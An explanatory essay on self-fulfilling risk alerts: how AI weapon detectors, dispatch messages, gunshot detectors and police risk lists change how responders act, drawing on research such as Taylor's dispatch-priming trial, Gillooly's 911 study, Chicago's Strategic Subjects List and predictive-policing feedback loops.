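# Self-fulfilling warnings: when an AI risk alert changes how people respond and raises the risk it predicted

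## How can a warning bring about the danger it announces?

A risk alert is a message or score indicating that a person, place or case carries a higher risk of harm. Police dispatchers attach alerts to emergency calls, child-protection agencies to reports of neglect, hospitals to patients who may be getting worse, and online platforms to posts and accounts. Software now produces many of these alerts. Responders are the people who act on an alert, such as officers, screeners, nurses or moderators, and a flagged case is whatever the alert singles out.

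An alert changes how responders approach a case, and the new approach has its own consequences. The Banner reported in 2025 that police in Maryland drew guns on a student after an AI weapon detector flagged him when he was holding only a bag of chips. An alert is a self-fulfilling warning if the responders' changed behaviour makes the predicted harm more likely than it would have been without the alert. Alerts are usually meant to make the harm less likely, and one that does so is called a self-defeating warning.

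The idea that a warning can cause the danger it predicts is older than AI alerts. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and explained it with a parable. In 1932, a false rumour spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and within days the bank is insolvent. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief true. He noted that this does not happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He was especially troubled by the aftermath, which he called a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right.

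Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White union members kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted them. Any study of an alert needs a similar comparison, because a plausible story is not enough. For example, Merton's bank parable describes a run that destroys a solvent bank, but Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed research on American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, and found little evidence that this happened often. The banks that failed had mostly been weaker to begin with.

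An alert also differs from a rumour in who believes it and who is harmed. In a bank run, thousands of people each do a little damage, every withdrawal makes the next more likely, and the believers lose their own money. An alert usually goes to one person or a small team with power over somebody else. Biggs describes this version as a sequence: X believes that Y is p; X therefore does b; because of b, Y becomes p. In one of his examples, police mistake an unruly crowd for a violent one and attack it, and the crowd fights back. The crowd need not share the police's opinion of it and can seldom correct that opinion. The police may also think it a much less serious mistake to attack people who would have gone home than to hold back from a dangerous mob. A responder to an alert is in much the same position as the police, and the institution also expects the responder to act on the message and,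 often, to write the report afterwards.

Merton required the original belief to be false. This is hard to apply to alerts, because most of them express a probability, and it is hard to call a stated risk of 20% false in any single case. Biggs's test is instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, also count predictions that helped to cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Biggs's test seems more useful for deciding whether to keep an alert, because it depends on whether the alert changed the outcome.

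### Five routes from the alert to the outcome

An alert can lead to the outcome it predicted, or to a record of that outcome, in at least five ways.

1. Expectation changes what the responder perceives. An officer who expects a gun may see one in an ambiguous hand movement; psychologists call this influence of earlier information on the perception of an ambiguous scene priming.
2. The response itself does harm or withholds help. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, describe defendants who go to prison after a high reoffending score and commit later crimes mainly because of prison, while van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe doctors who withhold an effective treatment because a model predicts a bad outcome.
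3. Closer looking records more. Extra patrols in a flagged district log offences that nobody would otherwise have written down.
4. The flagged person reacts to being treated as a risk, for instance by resisting, by avoiding the institution, or by living down to the label.
5. The altered records train the next model. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a lender charges a risky-looking applicant more interest and the extra cost causes a default, which can then enter the data behind later scores.

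How people react to their own scores is hard to study in the field, because researchers can't observe the same person under two different scores. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) avoided this problem with an online experiment in which 566 people played the borrower in an investment game. An investor could keep ten units of money or give them to the borrower, in which case they tripled and the borrower could return any amount of the thirty. For some borrowers, a machine-learning model used a questionnaire to predict whether they would return more than ten. Before learning their own prediction, these borrowers said how much they would return under each of the two possible predictions.

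Borrowers who heard of no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. Those who heard of an unfavourable prediction, which the investor had seen before investing anyway, returned 9.13, or 24.9% less. A favourable prediction raised the figure to 13.45. The unfavourable prediction caused the largest drop, 30.9%, among borrowers whose other answers suggested that they normally repay trust, and whom it therefore described wrongly. Part of the overall drop seems to have come from guessing at the investor's attitude, since borrowers who knew that the investor had not seen the prediction returned 10.45. The game was worth only about three dollars, so we can learn little from the percentages about a suspect or a patient. Also, people can react to a flag only if they learn of it or feel it in how others treat them.

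A responder's expectation can also affect someone who never hears of it. In an experiment reported in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave teachers at an elementary school the names of about a fifth of the pupils and said a test had shown that these children were due for a spurt in ability. They had actually picked the names at random. Eight months later, the named children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. This was a randomised trial, since chance determined which pupils the teachers were alerted to, and the researchers could therefore attribute later differences between the groups to the alert.

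Later experiments of the same kind suggest that the effect is real but modest. Biggs reports that when researchers planted the expectation early in the school year, 63% of the favoured pupils scored above the midpoint of the other group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. He adds that teachers' ordinary expectations are mostly accurate and that their influence fades over the years. The effect is much larger for some groups, though. In school data from Michigan, moving from a teacher's lowest to highest expectation predicted a rise from a C to a B+ for African American students.

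### What happened and what the files show

The real outcome is what happened to the people concerned. The recorded outcome is what the institution's files show, which depends on how closely the institution looked. King and Mertens illustrate the difference with a teacher who hears that a pupil will do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may only mark the pupil's essays more generously. The pupil's grades match the prediction either way, but in the second case the pupil has learned nothing extra. A multiple-choice test with a fixed key leaves much less room for generous marking.

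Police software that forecasts where crime will happen raises the same problem on a larger scale. More officers in a forecast area notice more of the crime there, so recorded crime rises even if residents' behaviour doesn't change. The officers may also deter people from committing crimes. Both can happen at once, so recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls. King and Mertens would call the rise in recorded crime a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs uses a stricter definition, under which a prediction must make itself come true. An observer who only comes to see what was predicted is showing confirmation bias. The stricter definition is the better guide to whether an alert did harm, although an arrest made only because of extra patrols still affects the person arrested.

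Merton mentioned self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", but economists were already worried about them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public reacts to them. Risk alerts are meant to provoke a reaction. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff who follow up with those patients can keep them at home, which makes the alert look like a false alarm. The other predicts death, and doctors who believe it may withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, which makes the prediction look accurate.

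### The outcome with and without the alert

Finding an alert's effect means comparing two possible outcomes for the same case. Y(1) is the real outcome if responders act on the alert, and Y(0) is the real outcome if they treat the case like any other, where 1 means harm and 0 means no harm. The response effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is the change in the real outcome that responders cause by acting on the alert. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody observes the other, which is called the counterfactual outcome. Machine-learning researchers study such effects under the name performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes them in the same causal terms, treating the use of a model as an intervention that makes the prediction one of the causes of the outcome.

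What an institution can observe is the gap between the harm its files show for flagged cases and the harm they show for unflagged ones. That gap is a sum:

observed gap = difference that existed anyway + response effect + effect of closer recording

The difference that existed anyway is the average of Y(0) among flagged cases minus the average of Y(0) among unflagged cases. This is the only part the designers of an alert set out to detect. The response effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among flagged cases. These two parts add up to the real gap because the real rate of harm is the average of Y(1) in the flagged group and the average of Y(0) in the unflagged group. Adding and subtracting the flagged group's average Y(0) gives the split. The effect of closer recording is the gap in the files minus the real gap. The split assumes that the alert doesn't affect unflagged cases, which is not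 quite true if, for example, the extra patrols in one district are taken from another.

An alert can appear to predict danger even when it contains no information. In an invented example, officers use force in 2% of calls when they approach normally, but would use it in 5% of the same calls if they approached with weapons ready. A department installs an alert that flags 10% of calls at random, and officers approach every flagged call with weapons ready. Out of 10,000 calls, 1,000 are flagged and 50 of those end in force, compared with 180 of the other 9,000. The flagged calls look 2.5 times as dangerous as the rest, but only because officers approached them differently. Without the alert, officers would have used force in 200 calls instead of 230.

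The alert flagged calls at random, so the difference that existed anyway is zero. If the files are complete, the response effect accounts for the whole gap of three percentage points. We can't deduce this for an ordinary alert, because it doesn't choose calls at random. The table compares the department with the random alert to three other invented departments, with all figures in percentage points.

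| Invented department | Existing difference | Response effect | Recording effect | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert finds riskier calls; officers approach as usual | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The alert is random; officers approach with weapons ready | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The alert is random; officers only file fuller reports on flagged calls | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The alert finds riskier calls; a calmer approach prevents the extra force | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

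The first three departments can have identical records, with force used in 5% of flagged calls and 2% of the others. In the department with the best alert, the two rates are the same, so an auditor who relied on the records would probably recommend scrapping the system. More refined accuracy statistics do not solve this problem, since van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can keep ranking patients well while its use harms them.

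The random alert can also come to look accurate. Suppose it flags addresses at random, and the department later trains a new model on its own reports. Force has been more common at the flagged addresses, so the new model rates them as dangerous, and officers keep arriving there with weapons ready. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general pattern as a loop in which developers fit a model and its deployment then shifts the data. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals." People have little reason to recheck the predictions, because the outcomes match them and the second alert is based on reports of real incidents.

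## Do police who are told to expect a weapon use more force?

The invented department with the random alert used more force because its officers approached every flagged call with weapons ready. Real officers also act differently after hearing of a weapon, at least in a shooting simulator. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor (2019) ran a randomised trial that varied what 306 active officers from 18 American police agencies heard from the dispatcher.

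Each officer faced a blank screen alone, holding a laser training pistol, and heard a report of a possible trespass by an unfamiliar white man who was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. The rest received a randomly chosen update on the way. Half heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and half heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. A video then showed the man facing them with his hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled out either a handgun or a phone, which he pointed at the officer as if to film. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives the results for both versions of the video.

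| What the dispatcher said | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Possible trespass only | 28% | 100% |
| Trespass; the man appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| Trespass; the man appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

The false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone, and the true report of a phone nearly eliminated that mistake. The exact percentages are uncertain because each of the six combinations of message and video had only about 50 officers, but both differences from the trespass-only group were statistically significant.

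The officers seem not to have noticed the message's influence. In Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*, Taylor recalled asking them afterwards why they had or hadn't fired. They often mentioned the hand coming out of the pocket, and none mentioned the dispatcher. An officer's honest report of a real shooting might likewise describe a threatening movement and leave out the message that made it look threatening.

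Taylor argues in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (University of Colorado Denver, 2020) that officers were mostly trying not to make a mistake and used whatever information they had. The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with a common explanation for such shootings, that officers always put their own safety first, because a cautious officer could have distrusted the report of a phone.

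### How an expectation could change the decision

A message about a gun might make an officer more ready to shoot before seeing anything, or it might change what the officer sees. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, used a model that separates these two effects. Their participants looked at pictures on a computer of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects, and pressed a button to choose whether to shoot.

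In the model, which psychologists call the drift diffusion model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, "shoot" or "don't shoot". The starting point represents any leaning the person brings to the scene. The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which the evidence then moves, and depends on how the person reads the object. Let the "don't shoot" threshold be at 0 and the "shoot" threshold at *a*, with the starting point *z* between them and the drift rate *v* positive if the evidence points towards shooting. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then:

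P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Some invented values reproduce Taylor's results closely. Suppose *a* is 2 and the sight of a phone gives a drift rate of −0.5. An officer who starts halfway, at *z* = 1, shoots 27% of the time. If a report of a gun moves the starting point to 1.6, the officer shoots 62% of the time, and if a report of a phone moves it to 0.32, the officer shoots 6% of the time. But an officer who starts halfway and misreads the phone, so that the drift rate becomes +0.25, also shoots 62% of the time. Researchers therefore can't tell from error rates alone whether the starting point or the drift rate changed. They also need the time each decision took, which is why Johnson and colleagues modelled both.

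The prior information in their study concerned the man's race. Untrained civilians who had no such information read the evidence differently for Black men and shot them more often. Among police officers, race shifted the starting point, but their decisions showed no racial bias. When the researchers told participants the man's race in advance, the bias disappeared in both groups. The researchers only predict how messages about weapons would work. Such a message may move the starting point, or it may make an ambiguous action, such as reaching for a wallet, look more threatening. The result on race still shows that advance information can make decisions fairer as well as worse.

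### From the emergency call to the scene

Researchers can hardly send false reports of guns to officers on patrol, so Gillooly (2022), in *Lights and Sirens*, used a natural experiment at a 911 centre in southeast Michigan. Each call goes more or less at random to one of the call-takers on duty, who chooses an incident type and a priority for the responding officers. Two similar calls can therefore reach the police with different priorities just because different people answered them. Gillooly studied 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults.

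The Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, describes Gillooly's method. Gillooly first measured how often each of 31 call-takers gave a high priority to the same type of call, and called this tendency "alarmism". Gillooly then checked whether alarmist call-takers were getting worse calls, and found that the caller's problem, the neighbourhood, the season and the police agency did not predict how alarmist the call-taker would be. Gillooly could then compare how officers classified the calls after reaching the scene.

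In an invented example, one call-taker rates 50% of calls as high priority, and another rates 30% of similar calls that way. Officers at the scene give a high priority to 25% of the first call-taker's incidents and 16.6% of the second's. Because the incidents are alike, the 8.4-point difference at the scene must come from the 20-point difference on the phone. The estimate is 8.4 divided by 20, or 0.42, which means that a high rating on the phone makes a high rating at the scene 42 percentage points more likely.

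Gillooly's estimate was also about 42 points. Officers were about three times as likely as average to classify an incident as high priority if the choice of call-taker had led to a high rating on the phone. The effect was strongest for mental health crises. The Council on Criminal Justice puts it at sixfold for those calls and twofold for assaults.

The calculation assumes that call-takers affect officers only through the priority they choose. An alarmist call-taker may also write more alarming notes, in which case the estimate would include the notes' effect. A high priority can also bring more cars to the scene sooner. Officers who arrive early may find a fight that would have ended before a slower car got there, so part of the effect could reflect real differences in what officers found. Gillooly measured how officers classified incidents, not whether they used force. The Council on Criminal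 Justice treats the link to force as a hypothesis for further research, and suggests comparing arrests and force between calls that reached more and less alarmist call-takers.

Recordings of individual 911 calls show how information changes before it reaches officers. In 2009 the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. came home from a trip, found his front door jammed and pushed it open with his driver's help. Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, analysed the call that followed. The caller mentioned two suitcases as a sign that the men might live there. When the call-taker asked if they had been breaking in, the caller said she had no idea. But the officers heard of a possible break-in by two suspects who had barged into the home and had suitcases, which now sounded like part of a burglary. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong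 way down a one-way street to reach the house, argued with Gates and arrested him.

In 2014, a caller reported a male with a gun in a park, but added that he was "probably a juvenile" and that the gun was "probably fake". The dispatcher passed on neither remark. An officer shot Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Rice was 12 and had been playing with an airsoft pistol. We can't know whether passing on the caller's remarks would have saved him, or whether Crowley would have arrested Gates after a milder message. Gillooly acknowledges that the Gates argument is counterfactual.

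Gillooly, a former 911 call-taker, thinks the exaggeration is partly a result of training. Call-takers learn that sending too many officers is a small mistake and sending too few could be a disaster. This makes sense if an excessive response only wastes police time, but less so if the response itself can hurt someone. Officers do reassess what they hear, though. In older research Gillooly cites, officers at some centres downgraded between 20% and 40% of crime calls after arriving.

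### AI gun detectors in schools

Software that looks for guns in camera images adds another step before anyone calls the police. The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses one such system, Omnilert. The company's staff screen the alerts first, and the district's safety staff then confirm or cancel them. The district should call the police only about confirmed alerts. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

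The bag of chips at Kenwood High School set off an alert at 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". By then the message no longer included the reviewers' finding that the image showed no threat.

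Four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Simpson (2026) summarises their complaint in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. No court has yet tested the allegations. The students allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The boys, who are Black, say they feared that one wrong move could get them killed. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because running "would have been a real problem".

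The response at Kenwood created a danger that had not existed at 7:03. If one of the boys had run or pulled a phone from his pocket, the officers would have faced much the same decision as the officers in Taylor's simulator, and they would have already heard the worst of Taylor's three messages. Kenwood was still not a self-fulfilling warning in the full sense, because there was no gun and nobody fired a shot.

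Maryland's inspector general for education published an investigation in November 2025. According to The Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the later message cancelling the alert, and the principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that the district review how many people receive alerts and hold training twice a year.

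The report also found that the software showed no racial bias, since it reacted to the position and movement of the student's hand. The student's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which a finding about the software can't settle.

The inspector general found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, points out that some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the claim in the students' complaint that over 99% of the alerts were false is too strong. The system's safety still depends almost entirely on the people who stop alerts from reaching the police. A principal who bypasses them will probably send officers to a scene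 with no real threat.

A similar alert in Florida that December put a middle school into lockdown. A system called ZeroEyes flagged a student wearing camouflage, and officers heard that a man was in the building with a suspected rifle at his shoulder. Zalaznick reports in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* that an officer was still searching the classrooms when dispatchers told him that, after a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. It was a clarinet, and the student had come dressed as a military character from a Christmas film. The human check had worked in Baltimore County and at first failed in Florida, but the Florida correction reached the officer before he met the student.

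People had reviewed the Florida image before the police set out. In a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said that a reviewer who hears from a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds may matter, will lean towards calling it a weapon. If Marlow is right, human review is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the alert has already influenced the reviewer. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of the opposite danger, that staff who see many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously.

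Schools have continued to report false alarms in 2026. A Pennsylvania high school that was helping to train a weapons detector that uses a different technology switched it off because it kept flagging everyday items as guns (TechSpot, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, 2026). However, Carder's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026) mentions a district whose detector identified six real firearms. A student wounded in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

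These cases show what can happen, but not how often, and people are much more likely to hear about a case like the bag of chips than about an alert that staff cancelled without incident. Maryland has ordered a broader evaluation of weapon detection in its schools. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) covers the first year, which was spent mainly on finding out what the state's 24 school districts use. The final findings are due on 1 December 2026. A useful study would also count how often officers drew weapons or used force after an alert, and compare schools that have detectors with similar schools that don't.

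### Gunshot detectors compared with emergency calls

The field evidence is better for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that alerts police to the sound of gunfire. Critics say it leads to more stops and arrests. *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Chicago by comparing ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about gunfire. One of its methods, the Knox test, counts the stops or arrests that occur close to an alert in both place and time, and compares that number with what chance would produce.

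Stops and arrests clustered around both alerts and calls. In most comparisons, the relative effect did not differ by the race of the person stopped, and the exceptions showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that the detectors may not add to the racial disparities that already result from how police respond to gunfire.

This is good evidence against the idea that an alert from a machine provokes officers more than a call from a neighbour does. It doesn't show that the alerts have no effect, because a 911 call is also a warning. If police respond the same way to alerts and calls, a detector that reports gunfire nobody phoned in will still lead to extra stops. That may have happened in Chicago. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024) reports that the number of 911 calls there did not change after the city began using ShotSpotter, so the alerts were presumably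 in addition to those calls. In Kansas City, calls about gunfire fell.

Piza also found that officers in Kansas City were 15% more likely to classify ShotSpotter incidents as unfounded, meaning they could not confirm gunfire. Possible reasons include false alerts and the use of revolvers, which leave no shell casings behind. The alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call and helped police recover more guns, but the number of shooting victims did not fall in either city. We can't tell from these findings whether officers used more force, since a stop can be calm or violent.

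### Simulators, streets and true warnings

Taylor's percentages don't describe real police work. Even with no message about a weapon, 28% of the officers shot a man holding a phone, in a scene designed so that he would thrust it at them. Officers on the street can often keep their distance, take cover or talk to the person first. The picture task that Johnson and colleagues used is even less realistic. According to a review in the Journal of Emergency Dispatch, participants in such a task see only a still image of someone holding an object, while real officers seldom shoot a person just for having a gun.

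The random assignment still makes it very likely that the message caused the difference within the simulator. Some real shootings follow the same pattern. In one case Taylor cites, officers heard that an elderly man was brandishing a revolver and shot him dead when he pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket. It seems reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction on the street, but not to estimate its size.

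Records of real force are hard to interpret. Gillooly's article on the Gates arrest cites a count of 153 unarmed civilians killed by American police in 2015, 83 of them in encounters that began with a 911 call. In Spokane, 66% of 114 incidents in which officers used force started with a dispatch. Johnson and colleagues estimate from a newspaper's database that in 55% of police shootings, officers had advance information about whether the person was armed. But more than half of the people who have contact with the police have asked for their help, so many violent encounters would begin with a call even if dispatchers had no influence. Dispatchers also mention guns more often when a gun is present. The records therefore combine the response effect with differences that existed anyway, and a study has to separate them, as Gillooly did for perception.

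The more serious objection is that officers and bystanders need true warnings. An officer who doesn't know about a gun may stand in the open or react too slowly. The Council on Criminal Justice raises the same worry about call-takers who routinely underestimate risk. Taylor's trial offers some support, since officers who had heard about a phone seemed to fire much later when the man drew a gun, although this was an informal observation. The error rates don't capture this delay, because a late shot at the gunman still counted as correct. They also show only the gun message's harm, because every officer shot the gunman with or without it. To judge whether such messages do more good than harm, a police department would need to know how often they are true and how much danger a delay adds.

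Taylor thinks it unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold reports of weapons or officers to ignore them, and recommends tactics that give officers more time before they must decide. Under the drift diffusion model, this may not always be enough. Suppose officers wait for twice as much evidence, which doubles the distance between the thresholds from 2 to 4. If the gun message had only moved their starting point to four-fifths of the way towards shooting, the invented error rate of 62% would fall to 44%. If the message had made them misread the phone, the rate would rise to 73%, because they would misread the extra evidence too. In that case, extra time would help only if it brought better information, such as a clearer view of the man's hand or a correction from the dispatcher.

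## What happens to people and places that police software marks as high risk?

Police software can mark a person or a city block as high risk for months, and officers can change what happens to that person or on that block just by turning up more often. The best-documented list of people marked as high risk comes from Chicago. Software estimated who was likely to be murdered, but the police seem to have used the list mainly to look for suspects.

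### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people. According to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the risk score behind the list counted how many of the people arrested with someone later became homicide victims. It also counted links to victims one step further away, through a shared associate. Recent links counted for more, and the estimated risk rose faster as links accumulated. Headquarters staff then adjusted the list by hand, so it did not simply contain the people with the highest scores.

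Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the list of names. The researchers watched 48 presentations at meetings where commanders were supposed to explain how they used the list, and more than two thirds never mentioned it. Most districts just told officers to make contact with people on the list, at home or when they saw them on the street.

The department refused to choose names at random, but its manual changes and district quotas had left many people with similar scores off the list. Saunders and colleagues drew their comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people. An unlisted person whose record implied a probability *p* of being listed received a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 50% chance gave a weight of 1 and a 10% chance gave a weight of 1/9. The listed people still had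 higher average scores, 269 against 209, and the researchers adjusted for this separately.

The table gives their estimates for the following year. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely for listed people. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the list had no effect.

| Outcome | Ratio, listed to similar unlisted people | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one contact card | 1.48 | 0.007 |
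| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |

Officers fill in contact cards after encounters, so the first row suggests that they did what their commanders asked, though they may just have filed more cards about people on the list. The list had no detectable effect on victimisation, the outcome it was built to predict, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a 63% fall to a 75% rise in the chance of becoming a shooting victim.

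The striking result, on arrests for shootings, is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and the plausible range for the ratio is about 1.2 to 6.7. Police attention may have somehow led listed people to commit more shootings, which would make the list a self-fulfilling warning. Alternatively, they may have committed no more shootings than before, and the police caught them more often.

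Saunders and colleagues checked when the shootings took place to see whether the list had caused new shootings or had led police to solve existing cases. The list could have led police to solve a shooting that happened before it existed, but couldn't have caused that shooting. If the list had caused new shootings, an unusually large share of the listed people's arrests should have been for shootings after March 2013. The share was 80% for listed people and 88% for the unmatched comparison group, so there was no sign of this. But the files gave dates for only five of the nine shootings, and four of those five came after the list, so one more dated case could have changed the share considerably.

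Saunders and colleagues had other reasons to favour detection. Police officials told them that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. Listed people did not become victims more often, which one might have expected if they were caught up in more gun violence. Extra police contact explained almost none of the extra arrests, and nobody in the interviews or meetings mentioned a surge in shootings by people on the list. Detection seems the more likely explanation, but these arguments are weaker than they look. The victimisation estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence, and a list could cause violence through how other people react to those on it, which contact cards would not capture. Saunders and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out a backfire.

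If detection is the explanation, the list changed the recorded outcome more than the real one. An arrest also doesn't prove that the police had the right person. According to Fortune (2016), John Hollywood, one of the researchers, blamed the programme's failure more on its implementation than on the idea of prediction.

### Robert McDaniel

Robert McDaniel, one of the people on the list, says that it got him shot. He was 22 and had been arrested only for minor, nonviolent offenses. In mid-2013, police officers came to his home with a social worker and told him that he was likely to be involved in a shooting, though they didn't know whether he would be the shooter or the victim. They offered to help him find a job and warned him that the police would be watching him.

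The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) recounts what happened next, mostly in McDaniel's words. Neighbours had seen the police arrive and leave without arresting him, and some decided he was an informer. He spoke to reporters to clear his name. Later a German documentary crew filmed him at home and at work, which made the neighbours more suspicious. Some men he knew asked him directly whether he was informing. A day or two later, someone in a passing car shot him in the knee. McDaniel says a person connected to the gunman told him many people didn't believe his story. In August 2020, two gunmen ambushed him in an alley near his home, which he also blames on the suspicion that he was an informer.

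A surveillance video shows the second shooting. The Verge found no police record of the first, partly because McDaniel couldn't remember the date and the department releases records only when a request gives a specific date and place. The reported motive for both shootings comes from his own account.

If he is right, this was a self-fulfilling warning, and the harm came through bystanders who saw the police respond to the alert. One case is enough to show that this is possible, but we can't tell from it what would have happened to McDaniel without the visit. According to Knight Science Journalism, the police commander who visited him knew that his best friend had been killed and told him that he could be killed too. In 2020, his neighbourhood had 72 of Chicago's 775 homicides. The documentary is another possible cause, although the crew probably wouldn't have come without the list.

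The Chicago study doesn't refute him either. Only one district ran a formal programme of visits with an offer of services, and it covered less than 5% of the listed people. The study followed people for only a year, but the second shooting came seven years after the visit. An average over 426 people could easily miss serious harm to a few of them. Chicago ended the list in 2019.

### How patrols can feed their own forecasts

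Other police software marks places as high risk. Extra patrols in those places record more crime, and if the software learns from the new records, its next forecast for the same places is higher.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere, while estimates based on a national health survey spread drug use fairly evenly over the city. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor. The algorithm estimates the crime rate in each small square of the map as:

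λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate, and each crime recorded at an earlier time tᵢ raises the rate temporarily, by an amount that depends on θ. The increase fades at a speed determined by ω. Only recorded crimes enter the formula. In the simulation, the software would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols find 20% more crime wherever they go, the gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares grew steadily.

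PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, and a company representative told Mic that this is because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Isaac replied that all police records depend on where police look and who reports crime. That is true, but the strength of the loop must vary a lot by type of crime. Burglary victims, for example, usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The 20% figure was also an assumption, not a measurement.

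Much also depends on the rule for sending patrols. In an invented example, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40 because police used to patrol A more. The department has 100 patrol shifts a month, and officers find a crime on one shift in ten. Nobody else reports crimes, and patrols don't deter them.

| Rule for sending patrols | Records after ten months, A and B | A's share of records |
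|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| In proportion, with a correction for patrols | 84 and 64 | 57% |

Under the first rule, the original error never goes away, because A gets 60% of the patrols and so 60% of the new records. Under the second, the error grows. The third uses a correction from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). If A gets 60% of the patrols, the department discards 60% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 40% of those they find in B. In the first month it keeps 2.4 of A's six crimes and 2.4 of B's four, so the shares slowly approach the true 50%.

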